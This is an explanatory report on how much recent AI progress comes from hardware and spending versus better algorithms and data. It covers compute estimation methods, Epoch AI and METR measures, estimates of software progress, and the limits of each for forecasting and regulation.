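# Hardware, algorithms and steady improvement as sources of AI progress and risk

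## The question and the quantities it depends on

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved quickly since about 2020. Most arguments about this improvement concern large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and other data and then produce text, software or actions on a computer. Almost everyone agrees that newer models can do more than older ones, but people disagree about what caused the gains and how dangerous they are.

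One common claim is that AI progress comes mainly from more and better computer chips, and less from better algorithms, the methods by which a model learns. Another is that small gains, if they continue, can make a model dangerously capable without any single breakthrough. These claims are easy to confuse because adding more chips suggests steady progress. Steady progress also sounds safe, or at least predictable.

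Settling how much past progress came from hardware and how much from algorithms would not settle the question of future risk. Whichever contributed more in the past, a developer can still push a model over a capability threshold, a level of ability above which the model can do serious harm or help someone do it. Buying another year's worth of chips can be enough, without any new ideas, and so can a year of minor refinements to the training code. Hardware can also grow in leaps while algorithms improve gradually. A company may open a data centre several times the size of its last one, while a few hundred engineers each reduce the cost of training by a percent or two.

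How much of AI progress comes from hardware and how much from algorithms affects what anyone could do about the risk. A government can count chips and restrict their sale, but it has much less control over a method, which can spread through a paper or an engineer who changes employers.

### How developers train and run a model

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. Training adjusts these strengths, which are called weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with contributions from more than 100 experts, describes two stages of training.

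Pre-training comes first. For text, it trains the model to predict the next fragment of a passage. The training program compares each prediction with the actual fragment and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. This repeats over billions or trillions of examples and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Post-training then adapts the model for particular uses. Developers may train it on examples of good answers, and may also use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program can check, such as the right answer to a maths problem.

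Inference is the use of a trained model. The weights no longer change, but every answer requires computation, and some answers require far more than others. A reasoning system writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers, and it tends to do better on hard problems when it can write more of them. Gains used to come largely from bigger pre-training runs. Bengio and colleagues report that since the start of 2025, gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation during inference.

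The unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip. Training compute is the total FLOP used to train a model, and inference compute is the compute used to run it. The largest training runs had probably passed 10^26 FLOP by 2025.

### What a scaling law says

To predict how additional compute will affect a model's error, researchers train a series of models of different sizes. They record the compute used to train each model and its final error, meaning how badly it predicts text it has not seen, and fit a formula called a scaling law to the results. The formula usually contains a power law, in which error falls by a fixed proportion each time compute rises by a fixed multiple.

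In an invented example, error = k / C^0.1, where C is training compute and k is a constant. Ten times the compute divides the error by 10^0.1, or about 1.26. If a run of 10^22 FLOP leaves an error of 4.00, then 10^23 FLOP leaves 3.18, 10^24 leaves 2.52 and 10^25 leaves 2.00. Halving the error therefore takes about a thousand times the compute. The first tenfold increase reduces the error by 0.82, and the third by only 0.52.

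Real formulas often include model size and the amount of data, and may add a floor below which error cannot fall. They also predict error on text, which is only an indirect measure of the ability to do a job or break into a computer network.

### Putting a price on an idea

A scaling law lets researchers express the benefit of a better method in terms of compute. In the invented example, the old method needed 10^24 FLOP to reach an error of 2.52. Suppose a new method reaches the same error with half the compute. Its compute-equivalent gain is 2, because a developer using the old method would need twice as much compute to reach that error.

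Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the accumulated gain. A developer who spends the full 10^24 FLOP on the new method has an effective compute of 2 × 10^24 FLOP, and the error falls to about 2.35. If the developer adds a second method with a gain of 3 that does not overlap with the first, effective compute becomes 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

This arithmetic assumes that a method cuts the compute needed by the same factor at every size of run. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the field, sets out the framework in its newsletter and warns that this assumption may fail. Some improvements are scale-dependent, meaning that their compute-equivalent gain grows as training runs get larger. A method might have a gain of 2 in a run of 10^20 FLOP and 10 in a run of 10^24 FLOP (again, invented figures). For such a method, a gain means little unless the size of the run is also given.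 Credit is also harder to divide between the method and the extra compute, because the larger saving depends on both.

Distillation is also hard to fit into the definition, for a different reason. A small model learns from the outputs of a larger one and comes close to its ability with a fraction of the compute, but only because someone has already trained the larger one. This saves compute on the small model but, as Epoch AI notes, does not help the developer of the largest model build a more capable one with the same budget.

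### Two words that cover too much

"Hardware" can mean better chips, more chips or longer runs. Training compute is the number of chips, times the top speed of each, times the share of that speed the run actually uses, times the length of the run. Ten thousand chips with a top speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, running at 40% of it for 100 days, deliver about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Doubling the number of chips, their speed or the days doubles the total, but only the faster chip is an advance in technology, since buying more chips is mostly a decision about money. This distinction affects how to divide the credit for AI progress, because Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while chip performance per dollar has grown only 49% a year since 2023.

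"Algorithms" is an even looser term. It can mean the architecture, or layout of the network, which changed when the field moved from the LSTM, an older design that works through text in order, to the transformer, which has an attention mechanism for picking out the parts of the input that matter most. It can also mean the training method, such as a new kind of reinforcement learning or a better balance between model size and the amount of data. People often stretch the term to cover the data itself, because filtering junk out of the training text reduces the compute needed for a given result, even though it doesn't change an algorithm in the ordinary sense.

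Algorithmic progress is the reduction in training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance that results from better methods. Software progress is the reduction from all causes other than compute, including both better methods and better data. Most published estimates measure software progress, whatever their titles, which is why Epoch AI calls the usual label of algorithmic progress "probably a bit of a misnomer".

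Longer reasoning at the time of use is hard to classify as either hardware or algorithmic progress because it depends on both. Developers had to find training methods that made the extra reasoning steps useful, and those steps use more chip time every time the model runs. A count of training compute leaves out that chip time.

### Two measures of capability

Researchers usually measure a model with a benchmark, a fixed set of scored questions or tasks. Once the leading models get nearly everything right, the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them, so tracking a trend over several years requires a measure that stays useful for longer.

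Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for this purpose. It combines results on 41 benchmarks into one score per model, using overlaps where several models have taken the same test. Suppose model A scores 90% on one test and 20% on another, while model B has taken only the second and scores 50%. A's scores suggest that the second test is much harder, so B's 50% is a strong result, and B can be compared with models tested only on the first. With enough overlaps, a statistical fit estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, reports that these capability estimates rise in a straight line over time, even though the method uses no information about dates or compute.

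The index's scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and a score is meaningful only in comparison with another score. The index's main weakness is that developers can tune a model to do well on the benchmarks it uses, which makes it overrate that model. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard for an employee.

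The time horizon, a measure from the non-profit AI evaluator METR, is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays experts to do most of the tasks and times them, then runs the model on the same tasks several times. It fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time, and finds the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

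A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours; the model usually finishes them much sooner. Its 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, and its chances on individual tasks vary. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at about a third and was erratic on the rest. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and computer security, and horizons in other fields can be very different. For tasks in which a model has to operate a computer by sight, horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter, according to a January note by METR (2026) on the measure's limits.

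The measure is also least precise for the most advanced models, where people most want to use it. The same note gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Long tasks were scarce. In March, METR (2026) counted about 230 tasks in its suite, none over 30 hours. Its November update added much longer ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Even so, the full title of that update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

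Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks barely get harder for AI as the time humans need rises from 2 minutes to 30. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is thus much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A steady doubling time may therefore hide a changing rate of improvement.

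### What would count as a breakthrough

A breakthrough here means one new idea or method that moves capability well off its earlier trend. A press release can make almost any new method look like a breakthrough, so testing the claim about risk requires a definition specific enough that evidence could rule a method out.

Testing whether a new method sped up progress requires a trend from before the method appeared, on a measure that stays the same afterwards. Suppose leading models have gained 10 points a year on some index, with a scatter of about 3 points around the trend line. A model 3 points above the line is within the usual scatter. A model 12 points above it is more than a year ahead of the trend and may reflect a real jump, and the evidence is stronger if later models that use the method also stay above the old line. A method might instead make the line steeper, and the departure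 would then start small and take a year or two to show. In both cases, analysts have to subtract whatever the developer gained by using more compute at the same time, and check that the remaining gain comes from one method and not from a dozen small ones released together.

The definition excludes sudden jumps in a single skill while general ability rises smoothly. Bengio and colleagues give the example of models becoming sharply better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. Such a jump could still matter a great deal for risk if a harmful act depends on that skill.

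### Who needs the answers

Forecasters extend these trends to guess when a given ability will arrive. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a January 2026 prediction that the longest time horizon on software tasks would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within two months a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, up from about five, and Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative.

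Developers must decide how much to spend on chips and how much on research, and which tests to run before releasing a model. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated plans in 2025 for managing risk as their models become more capable. Such plans work less well if a dangerous ability appears a year earlier than expected.

Lawmakers face a similar timing problem, since they may miss their target if they act early and may be too late to prevent harm if they wait. The split between hardware and software progress also affects which models a rule covers. Suppose a law applies only to models trained with more than a fixed amount of compute, and the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. After four years, that ability needs about an eightieth of the original compute, so models that have it may fall far below the threshold. Epoch AI warns that if methods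 spread easily, then soon after the leading models can help novices develop biological weapons, novices will have enough compute to train such models themselves.

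## Measuring the growth of computing power

Developers of leading models rarely publish their training compute, so forecasters and lawmakers mostly rely on outside estimates. Epoch AI maintains a public database of more than 3,700 models, and its *Estimation* explains how staff fill in the figures that companies leave out.

### Estimating a training run from outside

An analyst who knows the size of a model and the amount of its training data can count the operations. Language models read text in fragments called tokens. For each token, each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. The training program then works backwards through the network to find how to adjust the weights, and this costs about 4 FLOP more. The total is therefore:

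training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

If a model is trained on the same data twice, the tokens count twice. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Some models, called mixtures of experts, use only part of the network for each token, and only the weights in that part count in the formula.

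The other way to estimate training compute is from the chips used and how long they ran. OpenAI wrote that the largest version of ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, took roughly 2,500 V100-days to train, equivalent to running 2,500 Nvidia V100 chips for one day. A V100 has a top speed of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI assumed that the training run achieved 30% of this speed, a share known as utilisation. Multiplying 2,500 by 1.25 × 10^14, by 0.3 and by the 86,400 seconds in a day gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

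OpenAI did not state the utilisation or the number format. Large runs typically reach 30% to 50% utilisation, and assuming 50% raises the estimate to 1.35 × 10^22 FLOP. The number format can matter more, because chips work faster on less precise numbers. For MedBERT, a medical language model, such missing details could change the estimate fourfold. Epoch AI therefore prefers to count operations when it has enough information.

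When a company discloses too little for either calculation, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute using models whose training compute is known, then reads off the compute that matches the undisclosed model's score. When Epoch AI checked the method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, while the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24.

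Estimates of training compute based on test scores are also circular when used to separate the contributions of hardware and algorithms. A model that scores well because of a better algorithm will look like one trained with more compute. Epoch AI advises leaving these estimates out of any study of how compute relates to benchmark scores.

Each entry in the database has a grade that indicates its 90% confidence interval. "Confident" means within a factor of 3, "likely" within a factor of 10 and "speculative" within a factor of 31. The figure for GPT-4, about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, is based on second-hand reports about chips and running time, and Epoch AI uses it as an example of a speculative estimate. If leading runs grow fivefold a year, a threefold error equals about eight months of growth, and a 31-fold error equals more than two years.

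The trend across many models is more certain than the estimate for any single model, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4 to 6 for its fivefold growth rate. A legal threshold applies to one model at a time, so errors do not cancel in this way. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on models above 10^25 FLOP. In a search that ran to mid-2025, Epoch AI identified 33 models at or above that level and could not rule out another 22.

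### From Moore's law to the current trend

For decades the usual measure of growth in computing power was Moore's law, Gordon Moore's observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) showed that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs had grown far faster. Between AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017, it rose more than 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months. Doubling every two years would have produced a sevenfold rise.

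OpenAI's trend ended almost as soon as it was published, and the record for training compute barely rose over the next three years. In 2022 Epoch AI measured a wider set of models and found growth of about fourfold a year since 2010, which it revised in 2024 to between fourfold and fivefold. OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time is equivalent to about 11.5-fold growth a year. Extending that rate for seven years gives a figure more than 800 times higher than growth of 4.4-fold a year would. One likely reason the trend did not last is that it began with very cheap runs, and a budget of a few thousand dollars can grow a thousandfold much more easily than a budget of several million.

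The rates below come from Epoch AI's November 2026 dashboard, except for the doubling time of training cost, which follows from its growth rate.

| Quantity | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models, since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months |
| Cost of training | 3.5× | 6.6 months |
| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49× | 1.7 years |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months |

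Chip sales grew about sixfold in 2023, when the success of ChatGPT set off a rush for Nvidia's new H100 chip. Training compute can grow faster than chip sales for a while, because developers can run their chips for longer and take a larger share of the world's supply.

The fivefold rate describes the years up to early 2025 better than it describes 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that there is little data on leading closed models since then. The largest known training run is still that of xAI's Grok 4, a 2025 model, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI. Its predecessor Grok 3, released in February 2025, had already used about 4.6 × 10^26. The largest known run has therefore hardly grown in well over a year. Developers have probably both kept larger runs secret and used the extra compute for something else.

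Data centres are easier to observe, since satellites can photograph them and builders need permits. Analysts usually express their capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips with the same combined top speed. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known site is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents. It belongs to SpaceXAI, which was called xAI before its merger with SpaceX. The record in September 2024 was about 100,000, at the company's Colossus 1. The record has therefore risen fifteenfold in 26 months, doubling about every seven months, which matches the rate Epoch AI had fitted to it in June 2026.

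An H100 has a top speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second, so by the chip formula, Colossus 2 would deliver about 6 × 10^20 FLOP per second at 40% utilisation. If the whole site worked on a single job, it could repeat Grok 4's training in about ten days.

### Higher spending and cheaper chips

Training compute is the money spent on a run multiplied by the computing that each dollar buys. In the dashboard's figures, spending grows 3.5-fold a year and performance per dollar 1.49-fold, which implies that training compute grows about 5.2-fold, close to the measured 5. Because the two factors multiply, their shares of the growth can be compared by counting doublings. Spending doubles about 1.81 times a year and performance per dollar about 0.58 times, for a total of 2.39. Cheaper computing therefore accounts for about a quarter of the growth in training compute, and higher spending for about three-quarters.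 At these rates, a dollar would buy 3.3 times as much computing after three years, and the budget for a run would be 43 times as large.

The estimate that cheaper chips account for a quarter of the growth in compute is rough, partly because the training compute series starts in 2020 while the chip series covers only 2023 to 2025. Chip improvement was also uneven. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar rose at only 6% a year from the start of 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips. If spending growth is held at 3.5-fold a year, cheaper chips account for about 4% of the growth in compute at the slower rate and about 36% at the faster one. Even over the full three years, the 90% interval for chip improvement runs from 36% to 66% a year, which puts the share between 20% and 29%.

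The spending figure is no more certain. In an earlier study, Epoch AI found that the hardware and energy cost of leading training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1.

Performance per dollar also depends on whether a company buys or rents its chips. Epoch AI's series uses a chip's purchase price and the top speed on its specification sheet. But OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, and rents can rise while chips improve. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, most likely because those two companies were buying so much computing time.

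A breakdown by physical inputs gives a similar result. Epoch AI estimates that, for leading models since 2018, chip speed grew 1.41-fold a year, the number of chips 1.69-fold and the length of the training run 1.53-fold. On a logarithmic scale, faster chips account for about 27% of the growth in training compute. The rest comes from using more chips for longer, which costs money.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the number of chips in leading systems and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year, so they contributed equally to the growth in computing power. The study does not account for the length of training runs. Faster chips also usually cost more. Nvidia's GB300 delivers about 200 times the performance of its P100 from 2016 but costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation, so performance per dollar rose about 37-fold.

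Whichever series is used, most of the growth in training compute has come from bigger budgets, which are still rising quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That spending covers much more than training runs.

### What a count of final runs leaves out

Epoch AI's figures for training compute cover only the run that produced the released model. Before that run, a developer tests ideas at smaller scales, generates artificial training data and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much of developers' compute spending goes to this earlier work. They compared the cost of final runs at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, with the total research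 and development spending on compute that each company disclosed when it listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

Denain and Wu converted FLOP into dollars by dividing each run's compute by the chip's top speed and the utilisation, which gives the chip time, and multiplying by an hourly rent. A run of 10^25 FLOP on chips with a top speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, at 25% utilisation, takes about 11 million chip-hours and costs about $22 million at $2 an hour. They allowed utilisation to vary from 15% to 35% and rent from $1.50 to $3, so the same run could cost from $12 million to $56 million.

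Final training runs accounted for 22.6% of research and development spending on compute at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. For OpenAI in 2024 the share was 9.6%, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. The OpenAI figure is the least certain, because the total comes from investor documents that journalists saw before the year ended, and Epoch AI had to guess the cost of the largest run, for GPT-4.5, by assuming it used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At rents of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, that run would have cost between about $130 million and $1.2 billion. The final runs' share of FLOP is probably higher than their share of spending, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently. Still, the estimates would have to be very wrong for final runs to be the main expense.

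If most of the money goes on finding out what works, a competitor who learns the answer can build a similar model for a fraction of the original cost. The size of the final training run is then a poor measure of the computing needed to develop the model, and the two can move in opposite directions. Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although OpenAI's total computing power grew about fourfold in 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) derives that total from OpenAI's disclosures of electrical capacity, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Computing power rose more over the same period, about 17-fold, because newer chips do more with each watt.

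A growing part of that capacity goes to inference, or running finished models for users. OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, roughly a quarter of its compute bill, and Epoch AI estimates that inference took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. It also estimates that Anthropic spent about $2.7 billion on inference that year and $4.1 billion on training and research. Trends in training compute don't include inference.

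Counting FLOP is also a poor way to measure how much inference the world's chips can handle. Running a model depends heavily on how fast a chip can move data in and out of memory, which its peak computing speed does not measure. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while the raw computing capacity of its chips had grown 2.6-fold.

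## Estimating algorithmic gains from published models

People outside a company cannot see its training methods improve the way they can see its data centres in satellite photos. Researchers instead infer these improvements from each published model's release date, performance and training compute. If newer models match an older one with less compute, something else must have improved. The resulting estimate of software progress includes gains from better data.

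### Fixing a level of performance

The simplest approach starts with a level of performance that some early model reached. For each later date, the analyst finds the least training compute any model had used to reach that level. The slope of a line fitted to these minimums on a logarithmic scale gives the rate at which the compute requirement falls.

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, estimated algorithmic gains in image recognition. Their benchmark was the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier whose top five guesses included the right label for 79.1% of the test images in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. They retrained later designs, mostly from public code, and counted the FLOP each one used to reach that accuracy. By 2019, EfficientNet needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, because it made 22 times fewer passes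 through the training images and each pass took half the operations. The compute needed to match AlexNet had halved every 16 months, a fall of about 1.7-fold a year.

Small decisions changed the estimated gain. AlexNet had reached nearly all of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and if its makers had stopped there, the estimate would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule that controls how much each training step changes the weights. This often made a newer design look two to four times more efficient at reaching AlexNet's accuracy, with little effect on the newer design's final accuracy.

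The method also cannot measure any efficiency gain AlexNet made over earlier designs, because it starts with the first model to reach the chosen performance level. Hernandez and Brown therefore thought the 44-fold figure might be a serious underestimate.

The choice of performance level can matter even more. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, calculated that an easier or harder target could change Hernandez and Brown's rate by about a factor of ten. Old methods can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so new methods appear to save little. If the target is hard, old methods may not reach it even with vastly more compute, which makes the saving look enormous.

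More recent versions of the method replace the single benchmark with a combined index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* sorted language models into ten overlapping bands of capability and measured the yearly reduction in the compute needed to enter each band. The median reduction was about 10-fold a year, but it ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold across the bands.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which Aaron Scher wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with AI risk, found a median of 16-fold per year. The 60-fold figure in the title is a different summary of the same fitted lines. Scher forecast 20-fold progress for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

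### Fitting a scaling law that changes with time

Erdil and Besiroglu fitted one formula to 124 image models at once, so they didn't have to choose a performance level. They estimated that better methods halved the compute requirement every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues then applied the approach to 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023. They measured each model's error in predicting text from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank, an older text collection.

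Their starting point was a scaling law with separate terms for model size and data:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the model's error, N is its number of weights and D is the number of tokens in its training data. E is the minimum possible error. The second term is the error due to the model's limited size, and the third is the error due to its limited training data. A and B set the size of those two terms, and the exponents α and β determine how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

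To add software progress, Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with effective amounts that grow with the calendar:

N_eff = N × e^(g_N × (Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(g_D × (Y − Y₀))

Y is the date of the model and Y₀ is a fixed reference date. The rates g_N and g_D are how fast software makes each weight and each token more effective. If g_D is 0.9, for example, one token in next year's model is as useful as e^0.9, or about 2.5, tokens in this year's. A fitting program then searches for the constants that best reproduce the errors of all the models.

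The team tried about 90 versions of the formula, testing each by leaving out one model at a time and predicting that model's error. Their preferred version omits E, which they could not estimate precisely from their data, and lets A and B differ between text collections.

Because training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, effective compute grows at the sum of the two rates, g_N and g_D. The paper's coefficients imply that g_N is about 0.06 and g_D about 0.90, which add up to 0.96. The compute requirement therefore halves every 0.693 / 0.96 years, or 8.7 months. Refitting the model to resampled data gave a median halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At the median rate, the requirement falls 2.7-fold each year, which people usually round to 3-fold.

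The estimate of total algorithmic progress is more reliable than the estimates of how much came from data and how much from model size. When a fit gives a larger contribution from data, it gives a smaller one from model size, and neither contribution on its own is statistically distinguishable from zero.

The same paper gives the often-quoted figure of a 22,000-fold total gain between 2014 and 2023. That is about 2^14.4, or 14.4 halvings, which take 9.6 years at eight months each. The figure therefore fits a span from early 2014 to late 2023. Exactly nine years would give a gain of only about 11,600-fold.

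The 22,000-fold gain is also an extrapolation. Ho and colleagues found no pair of models in their data with a gain of even 10,000-fold. Over the same 9.6 years, the gain would be about 270-fold at the slow end of their interval and about 50 million-fold at the fast end.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses a simpler formula, capability = k × ln(training compute) + b, where k is how much capability rises with compute and b is the quality of the software. The study estimated k by comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, since models in the same generation share a training recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of about 6 a year (e^(0.297/0.168)).

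### Using prices instead of training compute

Developers publish prices more readily than training compute. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected archived prices per token from April 2024 to October 2025. They multiplied each price by the number of tokens the model used on a benchmark to get the cost of running it. They then estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell, excluding any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one.

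Prices also fall when companies accept lower profits. To limit this effect, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so competition should keep prices close to costs. For these models, the cost of a given score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, fell 4.6-fold a year. Hardware costs fell 30% a year, which accounts for a factor of 1.43 (1 / 0.7). Dividing 4.6 by 1.43 leaves 3.2-fold a year for software, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8. A test of competition mathematics gave 3.3-fold.

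This estimate concerns the cost of running a model, which can fall even if training costs don't. It also depends heavily on counting only the best-value models. When all open-weight models were included, the hardware-adjusted figure for GPQA Diamond was 0.85, so costs rose slightly, although the interval of 0.4 to 1.7 also allows for modest progress. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many developers were pursuing goals other than low cost, such as speed.

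The table converts the main results into yearly factors.

| Source | What the estimate tracks | Fall per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Training compute, image recognition | 1.7× | None given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Training compute, image recognition | 2.5× | 1.4–8× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues | Training compute, text prediction | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× (95%) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Training compute, combined benchmarks | 6× | 1–50× (across Llama generations) |
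| MIRI | Training compute, combined benchmarks | 16× (median) | 2–200× (80%, for Scher's forecast of 20×) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Running cost net of hardware, science questions | 3.2× | 1.5–6.8× (90%) |

### A worked example: gpt-oss-20b and GPT-3

An analyst can also hold compute fixed and see how much performance improves. Anson Ho, who worked on both of the language-model papers above, gives an example in a February 2026 newsletter post for Epoch AI. OpenAI used about the same amount of compute to train GPT-3 (2020) and gpt-oss-20b (2025), a small open-weight model, but gpt-oss-20b scores much higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

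To turn the difference in scores into a yearly rate, the analyst needs to know how much compute the older methods would have needed to close it. Ho estimates this from the relationship between pre-training compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's models that do not use extended reasoning. If the older methods had needed 300 times GPT-3's compute (an invented figure), the yearly gain over 5.2 years would be 300^(1/5.2), or about 3-fold. Ho estimates a gain of between 2-fold and 5-fold a year. Over that period, those rates imply that the older methods would have needed roughly 40 to 4,300 times as much compute.

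That wide range shows how hard it is to infer a compute multiple from an exam score. The comparison also counts every gain that didn't come from training compute as a software gain, including any from training on MMLU-style questions and any from help gpt-oss-20b received from larger models.

### Where the estimates go wrong

All of these methods have too little data. The capability bands in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* contain between 6 and 12 models each, and only the models that set a new low for compute determine the slope. The estimated gain is 400-fold a year in one band and 3-fold in another, slightly lower band.

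The estimate from the study's formula is just as fragile, since k comes from three families of four models each. Llama 2 gives a k of 0.20 and progress of 4-fold a year. Llama 3.1 gives a k of 0.12 and progress of 20-fold a year, because a lower k means that extra compute adds less, so more of the gain must come from better software. The researchers distrusted the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

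Short gaps between models can produce absurd rates. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain each month compounds to 5^12, or about 244 million-fold, a year. Scher's results include a line with a slope of 30,000-fold. Taking the median of many lines reduces the influence of such cases, but they suggest that the ordinary-looking slopes are very noisy too.

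Benchmark tuning is another possible source of error. If developers increasingly train for the tests, scores rise faster than ability, and software appears to improve faster than it does. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compared benchmarks that leading developers report with benchmarks they do not. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported ones, equal to about a fifth of a year's progress, but the difference was not statistically significant. Such a gap would affect the growth rate only if it grew over time, which the comparison did not measure.

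Distillation can make a small model look far more efficient than it is. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of the larger model it was trained to imitate and used 3% of the compute. A fixed-level comparison would record a gain of about 33-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* left out models known to be distilled. Putting them back changed the central estimate only from 6-fold to 5-fold, but developers often do not disclose distillation, so both estimates probably include some distilled models.

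The most serious objection comes from the researcher Parker Whitfill, who disputes the assumption that every developer has equally good software at any given date. Some have better methods and data than others, and if software quality is related to how much compute a developer uses, the fitted formula attributes the effect of one to the other.

Suppose, for example, that using ten times the compute adds 10 points on some index, and a year of software progress also adds 10. True software progress is then equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute each year. A large developer uses ten times the compute of a small one and has better software that adds another 5 points, so it scores 15 points higher. A year later, both use ten times as much compute as before, and both have gained 20 points.

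An analyst who assumes equal software will attribute the whole 15-point gap to compute. That leaves only 5 points of each developer's 20-point gain for software. Since 15 points now seem to equal a tenfold increase in compute, the analyst converts 5 points to a factor of 10^(5/15) and reports software progress of about 2.2-fold a year.

If the large developer's software is 5 points worse, the estimate is too high instead. Ten times the compute appears to be worth only 5 points, which leaves 15 points for software, so the estimate becomes 10^(15/5), or a thousandfold a year. The estimates are therefore too low if the developers with the most compute also have the best software, and too high if smaller developers have better software.

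Nobody knows which pattern dominates. Ho accepts that the true growth rate could be as little as a ninth of the one in his 2024 paper, which would mean one halving about every six years. He calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

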